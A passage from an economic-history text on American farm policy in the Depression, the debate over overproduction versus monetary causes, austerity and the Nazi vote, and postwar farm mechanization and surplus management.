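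Farmers grew angrier as prices fell. In 1932, members of the Farmers' Holiday Association in Iowa blocked roads to keep food from reaching market. Crowds stopped foreclosure sales or bid a few cents for a neighbor's goods and gave them back. In April 1933 a mob in Le Mars, Iowa, dragged a judge from his courtroom and threatened to hang him because he would not promise to stop signing foreclosures. Many states passed laws to delay foreclosures, and farm states that usually voted Republican had helped elect Franklin Roosevelt.

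### Paying farmers to grow less

The Agricultural Adjustment Act of May 1933 addressed the problem that had caused the Farm Board's appeal to fail. The government signed contracts with individual farmers and paid them to plant less, using money from a tax on the firms that processed their crops. The act aimed to restore crops' purchasing power to its level between 1909 and 1914, a standard known as parity.

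Supply control can raise farmers' income when demand is inelastic, because consumers then pay more in total for less food. With an elasticity of 0.25, cutting output from 100 units to 90 raises the price from $1 to about $1.40 and revenue from $100 to about $126.

Cotton was already in the ground when the law passed, so farmers plowed up about 10 million acres of it, a quarter of the crop. The government also bought and slaughtered about six million young pigs to prevent a pork surplus the following year. Many were too small for packers to process as meat and ended up as grease or fertilizer. People were outraged that officials were destroying food while families went hungry, and in October the government set up an agency to give surplus food to the unemployed.

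Farmers' receipts from crops and livestock rose from $4.7 billion in 1932 to $7.1 billion in 1935, still far below the $11.3 billion of 1929. The Act caused only part of this increase. Crop prices had already jumped in the spring of 1933, before farmers plowed up any crops under the Act, and the severe drought of 1934 reduced the grain harvest much more than the Act's contracts did.

The effect is easiest to see in cotton. Even after the plow-up, the 1933 crop was about 13 million bales, the same as the year before, because yields on the remaining land were high. In 1934 Congress added a heavy tax on any cotton a farmer sold above a quota. The crop fell to 9.6 million bales, and the price was about 12 cents a pound, nearly twice the 1932 price. But foreign growers, especially in Brazil, planted more cotton and took some of America's export market.

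The payments also did little for local business. Fishback, Horrace and Kantor (2005), in *Did New Deal Grant Programs Stimulate Local Economies?*, found that public works and relief spending raised retail sales in the counties that received it, while farm payments had no effect or a slightly negative one. This is consistent with the evidence from the spring of 1933, because farmers then earned more without producing less. Under the Act they produced less, which meant less work for laborers and less business for the firms that handled the harvest.

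The Supreme Court struck down the processing tax and the production contracts in 1936. Congress then paid farmers to plant soil-conserving crops instead of surplus ones, and in 1938 a new act brought back marketing quotas. These laws were the basis of the price supports that continued after 1945.

### What happened to tenants and sharecroppers

Landowners gained most from the payments. In the cotton South, sharecroppers did much of the work. These families owned neither land nor mules and usually received half of the crop they raised. Under the contracts for 1934 and 1935, the landlord kept all of the main payment for land a sharecropper left idle, and the sharecropper received half of a much smaller payment.

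The program also gave landlords a reason to get rid of sharecroppers. Suppose a landlord had five families on 20 acres each and agreed to leave 40 acres empty. He would need only three families, or he could dismiss all five, hire laborers by the day, and keep the entire crop and both payments. The contracts required landlords to keep their usual number of tenants as far as possible, but officials seldom enforced this. In 1934, black and white tenants in Arkansas founded the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union to resist evictions, and landlords and local police often attacked its members.

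In *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South*, Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013) used county data to show that the program played a significant part in displacing both black and white sharecroppers. It also displaced black share tenants, who ranked just above sharecroppers because they owned their mules and tools.

The number of sharecroppers in the South fell from about 776,000 in 1930 to 541,000 in 1940. Tractors explain part of this decline in Texas and Oklahoma, and some landlords used their government payments to buy tractors. But in Alabama, Mississippi and neighboring states, fewer than one farm in twenty-five had a tractor in 1940. Most families who left the land there lost their places before machines could do their work.

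## Was the Great Depression a crisis of overproduction?

Falling farm prices explain at most about a third of the drop in American output in the first year of the Depression. Many people at the time thought that industry, like farming, could produce more than people could buy, and that machines had made many workers permanently unnecessary. These beliefs influenced government policy in 1933, but the evidence supports only a small part of them.

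### Why people blamed machines

In September 1931 Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations coordinate output and prices in each industry under federal supervision. A year later Franklin Roosevelt, then running for president, suggested in a speech that the country might already have too many factories and should adjust production to consumption.

The Technocracy movement, led by Howard Scott, who presented himself as an engineer, went much further. Time magazine reported that his group had three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draftsmen working on an "Energy Survey of North America" at Columbia University. The Technocrats said that machines were destroying jobs faster than business could create them, and that a system based on prices could not distribute what the machines produced. They wanted engineers to run industry and to measure value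 in energy instead of money. According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, they believed output could keep rising to enormous levels under such management.

The movement became famous in June 1932, when the New York Times reported on it, and collapsed after Scott gave a rambling speech on national radio in January 1933. Economists had scorned it. The encyclopedia article *Technocracy Movement* suggests it nevertheless got people talking about machines and inequality, and probably made them more willing to accept federal intervention.

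In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He thought farms, mines and factories might soon need only a quarter of the human effort they then used. But he called the trouble "growing-pains" and expected it to pass. He also complained that the world's monetary system was keeping interest rates from falling fast enough.

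Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in 1928, before the crash, so he did not write it to explain the Depression. *Labour's Paradise Lost* (Skidelsky, 2012) points out that Keynes distinguished technological unemployment from unemployment caused by slumps. Keynes's 1936 theory, in which output falls because total spending falls, was about slumps.

### The American economy before the crash

Productivity grew quickly in the 1920s. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) reports that multifactor productivity, or output per combined unit of labor and capital, rose by about 2% a year outside farming between 1919 and 1929. In manufacturing, output per hour rose by roughly 30% between 1923 and 1929. Over the same period, hourly wages rose by only about 8%, while company profits rose by about 60%. Consumer prices hardly changed, so workers could buy about 8% more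 with an hour's pay. By 1928 the richest 1% of Americans received about a fifth of all income.

These figures fit Sismondi's old argument that workers who earn too little cannot buy what they make. But if that had been the main problem, unsold goods and unemployment should have grown during the 1920s. Unemployment was only 3.2% in 1929, and Peter Temin found that consumption did not fall as a share of national income over the decade. The rich spent their extra income or lent and invested it, and new industries such as cars, radio and electric power hired workers.

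Some industries did have gluts. Coal mines and cotton mills had too much capacity, and builders started only about half as many homes in 1929 as in 1925. Families also bought most of their new cars on installments, which the economic historian Martha Olney argued worsened the later slump. A buyer who missed a payment could lose both the car and the money already paid, so families worried about their incomes cut other spending to keep up their payments. Debt and unequal incomes made the economy more fragile, but they don't explain why it collapsed when it did.

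### How far output, prices and jobs fell

| United States | 1929 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending in dollars | 100 | 55 |
| Output, adjusted for prices | 100 | 74 |
| Consumer prices | 100 | 76 |
| Unemployment | 3.2% | about 25% |

Output and prices both fell by about a quarter, as happens when spending collapses. If cheaper production had caused the fall in prices, output should have risen. Investment fell by more than three-quarters and consumption by less than a fifth. The country still had the same farms, mines and factories, and people wanted more than they were getting.

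### Technical progress during the Depression

If productivity had caused the Depression by growing too fast, further rapid growth should have prevented a recovery. Field's research is a good test of this, because he found that productivity grew even faster after 1929 than before. He used two sets of estimates, by the economists John Kendrick and Robert Solow:

| Yearly growth in multifactor productivity, excluding farms | Kendrick | Solow |
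|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 1929–41 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 1941–48 | 1.3% | 0.9% |

Estimates of productivity growth after 1929 depend on which years are compared, because productivity often falls in a slump, when firms use their workers and machines less fully, and rebounds in the recovery. Kendrick compared 1929 with 1937 and found that productivity in the private economy, including farms, grew 1.6% a year, more slowly than in the 1920s. Field objected that 14.3% of the labor force was still unemployed in 1937, and used 1941 instead. That year is also an imperfect match for 1929, since unemployment was 9.9% and military spending had already reached about 5% of national output. But few of the methods firms learned in war production could have spread through the economy by then.

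*The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) gives a higher figure of almost 3% a year. Field attributes the growth mainly to electric motors in factories, industrial research, and new roads, bridges and dams. The number of people in industrial research rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933, while firms were dismissing most other kinds of workers. It reached 27,777 in 1940. Electric utilities raised their productivity by more than 5% a year.

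This progress did make it harder to end unemployment. According to a review of Field's book on the economics website Econlib (2011), the US produced 33% to 40% more in 1941 than in 1929 with about as many workers and as much capital. Spending therefore had to grow by a third or more just to keep the same number of people at work, and by even more to employ a growing population. In 1937 output was above its 1929 level, but millions of people were still unemployed.

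To this extent the Technocrats had a point. But unemployment fell from about 25% in 1933 to 9.9% in 1941 while technology was improving quickly, so machines had not made the unemployed permanently unnecessary.

### Money, banks and gold

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, turned a recession into a depression by letting the money supply shrink. Between 1929 and 1933, about 9,000 banks failed and the money supply fell by about a third.

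A small withdrawal of cash can destroy a lot of money. Suppose a country's banks have $100 of deposits and keep $10 in cash against them. Nervous customers withdraw $5, leaving the banks with $5 in cash against $95 of deposits. To get their cash back to a tenth of deposits, the banks must call in loans. Borrowers repay from their accounts, which reduces deposits until they reach $50. Counting the $5 in cash that customers now hold, the money supply has fallen from $100 to $55. The Federal Reserve could have stopped this by lending cash to the banks.

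Ben Bernanke, who later ran the Federal Reserve, argued in 1983 that bank failures also did harm by cutting off credit to sound borrowers. Local bankers knew which shopkeepers and farmers were likely to repay, and when a bank closed, those customers often could not borrow elsewhere. Bernanke found that failures of banks and firms helped to explain the fall in output even after he accounted for the money supply. Falling prices added to the damage by raising the real value of debts.

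The gold standard explains why so many countries had a depression at the same time. A central bank that was losing gold had to raise interest rates or restrict lending, even in a slump, but countries that gained gold did not have to lend more. France's share of the world's gold reserves rose from 7% in 1927 to 27% in 1932, which left less for other countries. After Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, investors feared that the US would follow and exchanged their dollars for gold. The Federal Reserve responded by raising its main lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5% in October, while banks were failing.

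Bank failures explain less about how the Depression began. Industrial production started falling in the summer of 1929, more than a year before the first wave of failures. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in 1928 and 1929 to discourage stock market speculation, which probably contributed, and home building was already weak. Temin argued that in 1930 spending fell first and reduced the demand for money. His evidence was that interest rates fell, when a shortage of money would have raised them. Defenders of the monetary explanation can reply that prices were also falling, so borrowing was more expensive than it looked.

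Overproduction therefore explains the trouble in farming, coal and a few other industries. An explanation based on money, banks and the gold standard better accounts for why the slump became so deep and spread so widely. It also predicts that countries would recover once they left gold.

### Which countries recovered first

| | Left gold | 1929–31 | 1931–33 | 1933–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1931 | −6% | +4% | +11% |
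| United States | April 1933 | −14% | −14% | +21% |
| France | September 1936 | −9% | 0% | −3% |

(These are approximate changes in total output, from Angus Maddison's estimates for Britain and France and official accounts for the US.)

*Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (Eichengreen and Sachs, 1984) found the same pattern in a larger group of countries. Those that lowered the value of their currencies early recovered early. Their exports became cheaper for foreigners, and their central banks no longer had to protect a fixed price of gold. Each devaluation hurt trading partners by reducing their sales, but Eichengreen and Sachs concluded that the world would have recovered sooner if more countries had devalued, because they could all have expanded their money supplies.

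Bouscasse notes that this comparison doesn't prove that devaluation caused the recovery, because the state of a country's economy may have influenced its decision to devalue. The comparison also shows only that some countries did better than others, and Britain may have pulled ahead of France partly because Britain's devaluation hurt France. *Competitive devaluations in the 1930s* adds that Eichengreen and Sachs compared currency values only in 1929 and 1935, and so missed the changes in between. Tariffs also mattered, and Britain raised its own in 1931 and 1932.

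Later research has strengthened the case. *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2024) uses more than 230,000 monthly and quarterly observations from 27 countries to estimate how much inflation people would have expected at the time. Where a country left the gold standard on a clear date, expected inflation rose soon afterwards, which made borrowing cheaper in real terms. Nobody surveyed the public about inflation in the 1930s, so these are estimates of what a well-informed person could have predicted, but the pattern is similar across many countries.

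Leaving gold did not work equally fast everywhere. In Britain, exporters benefited first, according to *Devaluation, Exports, and Recovery from the Great Depression*. The authorities did not fully use their new freedom to lower interest rates until June 1932, and expectations about prices did not change decisively until January 1933. This may be why British output grew slowly at first.

### The change in American expectations in 1933

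The British government mainly wanted to stop prices from falling, but Roosevelt said he wanted to raise them back to their pre-Depression level. He took the dollar off gold in April 1933 and in January 1934 fixed the price of gold at $35 an ounce, up from $20.67.

Temin and Barrie Wigmore argued in 1990 that this ended the Depression's economic decline because people stopped expecting deflation once they saw that the government had adopted a new policy. The review article *Liquidity Traps* describes their argument as one about a change of regime, meaning a change in the rules that people expect a government to follow. A single increase in the money supply might have done little if people had expected the government to reverse it.

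These expectations affect spending through the real interest rate, which is roughly the interest rate minus expected inflation. If people stop expecting prices to fall by 5% and start expecting them to rise by 3%, the real cost of a 2% loan drops from 7% to −1%, and it makes sense to buy a truck or a machine now instead of waiting. This can happen without the central bank lowering the interest rate, which was useful in 1933, when short-term rates were already close to zero.

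The economist Gauti Eggertsson estimated in 2008 that the change in expectations accounted for 70% to 80% of the American recovery between 1933 and 1937. This figure comes from a model and includes the effect of government spending, which made the promise of higher prices more believable. The timing of the recovery is stronger evidence that expectations mattered. Industrial production had fallen for most of three and a half years before it surged in the spring of 1933, although higher farm incomes and the reopening of the banks also helped.

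The surge stopped at the end of July. The economics blog Uneasy Money discusses two explanations by the economists Andrew Jalil and Gisela Rua. Roosevelt may have decided prices had risen enough, leading people to expect less inflation. The other possible cause was a new law that raised firms' costs.

### Cartels and wage floors

That law was the National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA) of June 1933. According to the economist Harold Cole, quoted on the blog Anti-Dismal (2008), Roosevelt blamed the Depression on "excessive competition", which had reduced prices and wages and therefore demand. Under the Act, each industry wrote a code that set minimum wages and maximum hours. Many codes also limited price cuts or output, and the government stopped enforcing antitrust law against firms that followed them. The cotton textile code, for example, set a minimum wage of $12 to $13 a week and limited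 mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week.

Average hourly factory pay rose by about a fifth in the second half of 1933, even though millions of people were looking for work. The Cato Institute, citing research by the economic historian Christopher Hanes, argues that the codes caused this rise. Without them, employers who needed more labor could have hired unemployed people at the existing wage.

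*New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004) attributes the incomplete recovery to these policies. Cole and Ohanian calculate that output per adult was 39% below its long-run trend in 1933 and still 27% below in 1939. In their model, firms could fix high prices as long as they paid high wages. Firms sold less at those prices and needed fewer workers, and the unemployed could not get jobs by offering to work for less. They estimate that the policies account for about 60% of the gap between actual output and the trend, and delayed full recovery by seven years.

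*Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (Eggertsson, 2012) reaches the opposite conclusion. Eggertsson agrees that cartels and high wages normally reduce output. But when interest rates are at zero and people expect deflation, a policy that makes them expect higher prices lowers real interest rates, which increases spending. In his model, the extra spending outweighs the harm from cartels. The policy has to be temporary, because it becomes harmful once the emergency is over.

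The two models differ mainly in what limits output. Firms don't hire in Cole and Ohanian's model because labor costs too much, and in Eggertsson's because they lack customers. Econlib's *Pro and contra* (2016) accepts Eggertsson's argument that a cheaper dollar raised spending by raising expected inflation, but rejects the idea that restricting supply could do the same. Ji's *The Effect of New Deal Policies Revisited* (2021) points out that Eggertsson's result depends on how strongly spending and production respond to inflation. Under another plausible assumption, the same policies reduce output in Eggertsson's model.

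The events of 1933 don't fit Eggertsson's argument well. Expected inflation had already risen before the codes took effect, and production fell afterwards, though part of that fall was probably because firms had rushed to produce goods before their costs went up. Cole and Ohanian's large estimate is also doubtful, because output grew by about 9% a year between 1933 and 1937. The recovery was incomplete because the slump had been so deep, not because growth was slow.

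The Supreme Court struck down the NIRA in May 1935. A law passed that summer strengthened unions, but many employers ignored it until the Court upheld it in April 1937. Neumann, Taylor and Taylor's *The Behavior of the Labor Market* uses the 22 months between the two rulings as a test, because the government interfered relatively little with wages and prices then. Output grew by about 13% in 1936, as critics of the NIRA would expect. But that year the government also paid a large bonus to war veterans, and gold from Europe was increasing the money supply.

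On balance, the codes probably slowed hiring, because they raised prices by making firms produce less. Monetary policy also raised prices, but it let firms sell more.

### Shorter hours and public spending

Sharing work seemed sensible if there was only so much of it to do. In April 1933 the Senate passed a bill to limit the working week to 30 hours. Roosevelt's administration preferred the NIRA codes, most of which set a limit of about 40 hours. The average factory week fell from about 44 hours in 1929 to 35 in 1934.

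Suppose a factory needs 4,800 hours of work a week. It can employ 100 people for 48 hours or 120 people for 40. If it switches to the shorter week and hourly pay stays the same, 20 more people have jobs, but each of the original workers loses a sixth of their income, and workers as a group have no more money to spend. If the government makes the factory keep weekly pay the same, its hourly labor cost rises by 20%, and it may employ fewer people or raise its prices.

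Sharing work spread the hardship more evenly but did little to end the slump. Ohanian reports that total hours worked per adult stayed more than 20% below normal throughout the 1930s. Part of the reduction lasted, because a 1938 law gradually established a standard 40-hour week, beyond which employers had to pay extra.

Public spending could raise demand directly. Federal spending grew from about 3% of national output before the Depression to about 10% in 1934, and government programs employed millions of people. The Levy Economics Institute (2024) argues that these programs helped growth far more than the NIRA hurt it. The usual unemployment figures understate the programs' effect on jobs because they count people on work relief as unemployed. The economist Michael Darby counted them as employed and got an unemployment rate of 9.2% for 1937 instead of 14.3%.

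But the federal deficit never exceeded about 6% of national output, which had fallen by a quarter. State and local governments were raising taxes. The economist E. Cary Brown concluded in 1956 that fiscal policy failed to bring recovery "not because it did not work, but because it was not tried". In 1937 the government cut spending and collected new payroll taxes, while the Federal Reserve required banks to hold more reserves. Industrial production fell by about a third within a year.

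Public works also had a lasting effect on supply. Field reports that the value of streets and highways rose from 6.5% of private fixed capital in 1929 to 10.7% in 1941. The roads helped trucking, shops and home building for decades.

Military spending rose from $6.3 billion in 1941 to $80.5 billion in 1945, and unemployment almost disappeared. Factories that had seemed too large for the country's needs could not keep up with orders. The war is imperfect evidence, since the armed forces took 12.1 million people and the government rationed many consumer goods. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the belief that machines had left too little work to do.

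### Austerity, bank failures and the Nazi vote

Germany's slump was about as severe as America's. Industrial output fell by 40%, and about a third of the workforce was unemployed at the worst point. The Nazi Party received less than 3% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in September 1930 and about 37% in July 1932.

Heinrich Brüning, Germany's chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, responded to the slump by balancing the budget. He raised most taxes, cut civil servants' pay and restricted unemployment benefits, largely by emergency decree. Adjusted for prices, central government spending fell by 14% between 1930 and 1932, and state spending fell by 8%. Brüning hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to end the payments Germany owed for the First World War. He also had few ways to borrow, because foreigners had stopped lending.

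Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, compared voting in about 100 cities and 1,000 districts and found that the Nazis gained more votes where spending fell more or taxes rose more. VoxEU's *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* puts the effect at 2 to 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of austerity, roughly the difference between a typical place and one with noticeably harsher cuts. Cuts to health and welfare mattered most, and the Nazis also did better where death rates rose.

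Places with deeper cuts may already have had weaker economies. To address this, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used the fact that the same national cuts hit cities harder if they depended more on central government money. They also compared neighboring districts on opposite sides of state borders. Both methods gave similar results for spending. The evidence on taxes is weaker. Higher wage taxes had almost no measurable effect on the Nazi vote in 1932, and the effect was clear only in March 1933, when the Nazis were already in government and intimidating voters.

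Unemployed workers were more likely to turn to the Communists. Austerity seems to have moved people who still had something to lose, such as the self-employed and civil servants.

Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2021), in *Financial crises and political radicalization*, studied the failure in July 1931 of Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank. They divided 209 cities by whether they were exposed to Danatbank, either through a local branch or through its loans to important local firms. Incomes fell by an average of 14% across all the cities, and by a further 7.8 percentage points in the exposed ones. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by up to 2.9 percentage points more in the exposed cities than in the others. The two groups had voted for the Nazis at similar rates before the bank failed.

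Hardship alone does not explain this result. Dresdner Bank failed in the same month and did similar economic damage, but the cities that depended on it did not turn to the Nazis in the same way. Nazi newspapers had blamed the crisis on Danatbank's Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt. In cities with a history of antisemitism, exposure to Danatbank added about 6 percentage points to the Nazi vote share.

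These effects explain only part of the Nazis' rise. About 46% of the cities were exposed to Danatbank, so an extra 2.9 points in those cities averages about 1.3 points across all the cities, out of a total gain of 17. The bank's failure also frightened people elsewhere and deepened the national slump, which a comparison between cities cannot measure. Even if milder austerity had cut the Nazis' vote share by 5 points in July 1932, they would still have been the largest party.

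An early version of the austerity study by Galofré-Vilà and his coauthors suggests that looser policy might have denied the Nazis and their allies the narrow majority they won in March 1933, with about 52% of the vote. But Hitler was already chancellor by then. The Nazi vote had slipped to 33.1% in November 1932, after a new government had begun modest job programs and the economy had started to improve. President Paul von Hindenburg still appointed him in January 1933.

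## Farm mechanization and food surpluses after 1945

The Second World War ended the American farm surplus as well as unemployment, because the armed forces and the Allies bought almost everything farmers could grow. The surplus returned within a few years after the war ended. By then, farm productivity was rising much faster than in the 1920s, and about two-thirds of farm jobs disappeared between 1940 and 1980. Even so, the country had no general slump in the decades after the war.

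### A faster change than in the 1920s

*Efficiency of Labor* (Hecht and McKibben, 1960) reports that output per hour of farm work grew by 1.6% a year between the world wars, 5.2% a year from 1945 to 1950, and 6.5% a year in the 1950s. Output per hour doubles in 44 years at 1.6% growth and in 11 years at 6.5%. Tractors replaced most of the remaining horses, and better seed, cheap fertilizer and pesticides raised yields.

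| United States | 1940 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm output (1940 = 100) | 100 | about 150 | over 200 |
| Farm workers | 11 million | 7 million | under 4 million |
| Food's share of disposable income | over 20% | about 17% | about 13% |

By 1979 one farm worker produced enough for 68 people, according to *Economic Indicators of the Farm Sector*. This figure overstates the gain somewhat, because it leaves out the people who made the tractors and fertilizer. Durost and Black, in *Changes in Farm Production and Efficiency, 1977*, found that farmers' total use of labor, land, machines and materials had stayed about constant for two decades. Counting all of these inputs, Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005), in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, put farm productivity growth at 1.9% a year between 1948 and 1999, which was still faster than the 1.3%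 in manufacturing.

The price of wheat fell from $2.00 a bushel in 1950 to $1.24 in 1968, although overall consumer prices rose 44%. Farming therefore had a glut while the rest of the economy had mild inflation. Total employment roughly doubled between 1940 and 1980, and unemployment stayed below 8% from the end of the war until 1975.

The trouble in farming did not spread to the rest of the economy partly because farmers had used their wartime earnings to pay off debt, so lower prices ruined fewer of them and fewer of their banks than in the early 1930s. People who gave up farming could also usually find other work, which they could not do in the early 1930s, and government programs kept farm incomes from collapsing. Farming's small size is only part of the explanation, since it produced 6.8% of national output in 1945, not much less than the 7.7% of 1930.

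### Why people did not eat much more

In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel studied the budgets of Belgian working families and found that poorer families spent a larger share of their money on food. Engel's law says that as people get richer, their spending on food rises by a smaller percentage than their income. The income elasticity of demand for food, the percentage rise in purchases when income rises by one percent, is therefore below 1. For American farm products it was probably around 0.2.

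If prices do not change,

growth in food demand = population growth + income elasticity × growth in income per person

Suppose the population grows by 1.7% a year, income per person grows by 2%, and each 1% rise in income raises food demand per person by 0.2%. Total demand for food then grows by 1.7 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.1% a year. If farmers produce 2.6% more each year, they can sell the extra half a percent only by lowering the price. With a price elasticity of 0.25, the price has to fall by about 2% a year relative to other prices, or by about a third over 20 years.

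Some of the surplus grain went to feed cattle, which eat several pounds of it for each pound of beef. Americans ate about three-quarters more beef per person in 1970 than in 1950. They also spent more on restaurant meals, but most of that money went to cooks, waiters and landlords rather than to farmers. Gardner (2006) reports in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* that the real prices of farm products fell by half over the century.

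### Cochrane's treadmill

In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane explained why farmers kept buying new technology even though it lowered the prices they received. Suppose wheat sells for $2.00 a bushel and costs $1.80 to grow, and a new machine reduces the cost to $1.50. The first farmers to buy it earn 50 cents a bushel instead of 20. As others follow, output rises and the price falls, say to $1.70. Farmers with the machine are back to earning 20 cents, while those without it lose 10 cents and have to buy the machine or quit. Cochrane called this a treadmill because most farmers had to keep adopting new methods just to earn what they had before, while their customers benefited from lower prices.

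Farmers who quit often sold their land to neighbors who wanted to spread the cost of a large machine over more acres. The number of American farms fell from about 6.5 million around the First World War to fewer than 4 million in 1960. By then, more than two-fifths of farmland transfers enlarged existing farms, up from a fifth in 1950, according to Hecht and McKibben.

The treadmill describes falling prices and farm closures well, but the farmers who stayed did better than it suggests. They earned more from larger farms, and many also took other jobs. Dimitri and colleagues report that more than half of farm households had off-farm income by 1970. Farm households used to earn less than the national average, but by 2002 they earned nearly $8,000 more. Price supports also slowed the treadmill by keeping prices from falling, so farmers could keep more of the savings, and they bid up the price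 of land.

### The mechanical cotton picker

Wheat farmers had used harvesting machines for generations, but cotton was much harder to pick by machine. When the inventor John Rust demonstrated a picker in Mississippi in 1936, a Jackson newspaper called for it to be sunk in the Mississippi River, according to Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention*. International Harvester began producing a different picker commercially in 1948. Its wet, barbed spindles turned among the branches and pulled the cotton out of the open pods.

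A worker picked about 15 pounds of cotton an hour by hand. In Mississippi, a bale took 1,334 pounds of cotton, including the seeds, so picking one by hand took almost 90 hours. A mechanical picker with a driver and a helper took little more than an hour. Once farmers also used tractors and weedkillers, the work needed to grow and harvest an acre of cotton fell from 125 hours to 25, according to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*.

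Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, estimated what each method cost farmers, adjusted for inflation:

| Cents per pound of cotton | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Arizona, New Mexico | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Southeast | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Machines picked 10% of the American cotton crop in 1951 and 90% about sixteen years later. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, found that the Southeast started mechanizing last but went from 10% to 90% in nine years, faster than any other region. In 1947, International Harvester estimated that it could sell 7,113 cotton pickers in total, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000.

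Planters in the Delta mechanized more slowly than one would expect from the cost figures. Even those who bought a mechanical picker still needed field hands to thin and weed the cotton in early summer, until good weedkillers removed that need in the late 1950s. Most of the displacement of farm workers in the South therefore came after 1959, when farmers already knew how to do every stage of the work by machine.

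### Whether workers left or lost their places

More than four million Black people moved out of the South between 1940 and 1970. *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) attributes 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher wages in other industries and 21% to cheaper machine harvesting. *The Second Great Emancipation* (Holley, 2000) also argues that workers left for better opportunities, and that the machine allowed cotton growing to continue without them.

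Grove and Heinicke objected that pay for picking would then have risen, as farmers competed for the remaining workers. Instead, the rate for picking a given weight of cotton fell by 31% in real terms between 1949 and 1964. This is good evidence that farmers' demand for pickers was shrinking. Hourly earnings may have fallen less, because cotton yields rose by 81% and a worker can pick faster in a field with more cotton.

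Grove and Heinicke estimated that cheaper machines explain about half or more of the decline in hand picking, and outside wages much less. This is their preferred estimate, and it allows higher yields to affect how many pickers farmers want. If they assume no such effect, as Peterson and Kislev did, outside wages explain 26% of the decline and machines 10%. The preferred estimate is more plausible because a farmer with twice as much cotton to harvest by hand needs more pickers, but it still leaves much of the decline unexplained, and its figure for outside wages is imprecise.

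The two sides are also partly describing different years. About 1.5 million Black people left the South in the 1940s, when machines picked very little cotton. They left for jobs in war industries and to escape racial segregation and violence. Delta planters complained of a labor shortage and, according to *Somos Amantes Del Trabajo*, brought in more than 300,000 temporary workers from Mexico between 1948 and 1964, which also helped them avoid paying local workers more. The mechanical picker was a stronger cause of migration from the late 1950s, but Heinicke's earlier research attributed at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the picker alone.

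The Soil Bank, a government program that began in 1956, reduced the work further by paying farmers to leave land out of production. In 1958 they withdrew 4.9 million acres from cotton, equal to 29% of the area planted two years earlier. Hand picking fell much faster during the program than in other years, even after Grove and Heinicke accounted for machines and prices.

Congress had funded research to adapt cotton growing to machines, but it did not pass proposals to retrain field workers or help them move. Those who stayed often had less schooling than those who left, and they could find little other work nearby. When senators visited the Delta in 1967, they found malnourished children in families with almost no income. Parts of the old cotton belt are still among the poorest rural areas in the country.

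The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that mechanization also changed national politics. Southern landowners had opposed federal welfare programs partly to keep workers dependent on their employers. Once the landowners no longer needed those workers, their representatives in Congress had less reason to block welfare and civil rights laws. This probably made reform easier, but it does not explain the civil rights movement, which won major victories before most cotton farms in the Southeast had bought a mechanical picker.

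### How the United States managed its surpluses

After the war, Congress kept the price supports that had grown out of the Agricultural Adjustment Act. A farmer could borrow from the government at a fixed rate per bushel, with the crop as security. If the market price stayed below that rate, he handed over the crop and kept the money. This put a floor under prices but encouraged farmers to grow more than other buyers would take. By 1959 the government had about $9 billion tied up in farm products, and in 1961 the country's wheat stocks were larger than a year's harvest.

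Paying farmers to idle land reduced the surplus by less than the acreage suggests, because farmers usually retired their worst fields and used more fertilizer on the rest. In the 1960s the government idled between 40 and 65 million acres in most years, yet total farm output kept growing. The programs probably slowed that growth, and paying farmers to idle land cost less than storing grain indefinitely.

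A 1954 law let the US government sell surplus food abroad on easy terms or give it away. For about a decade, this food aid made up roughly a quarter of American farm exports. In 1966, after a severe drought, India received about a fifth of the US wheat crop, which helped prevent a famine. But the economist Theodore Schultz had warned in 1960 that regular shipments would lower prices for farmers in recipient countries. Food aid could therefore move part of the glut to those countries.

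Food stamps, which poor families could exchange for groceries, became a national program after 1964. At first families had to pay for part of their stamps, which excluded some of the poorest people in the Delta until Congress dropped the requirement in 1977. In 1980 the stamps reached about 21 million people and cost about $9 billion. They did much more for hungry families than for farmers. A family that gets a dollar of stamps can spend some of its own cash on other things, so its food spending may rise by only about 30 cents. If farmers receive a third of what shoppers pay, they gain about 10 cents.

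In 1965 Congress lowered the price supports and began giving farmers more of their aid as direct payments. Payments rose from $0.7 billion in 1960 to $3.7 billion in 1970. Most of the money went to large farms, because a farmer with more land or a bigger crop qualified for more. One California cotton company received over $4 million in a single year, and in 1970 Congress limited payments to $55,000 per crop for each farmer. Landowners gained even when they rented out their farms, since tenants would pay more for land that came with a subsidy.

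Dimitri and colleagues conclude that farm policy sometimes sped up or slowed the decline in farming but never reversed it. They think income support probably slowed the movement of workers out of farming. That gave some families more time to adjust, but landless farm laborers received little of this support.

### Butter mountains and direct payments in Europe

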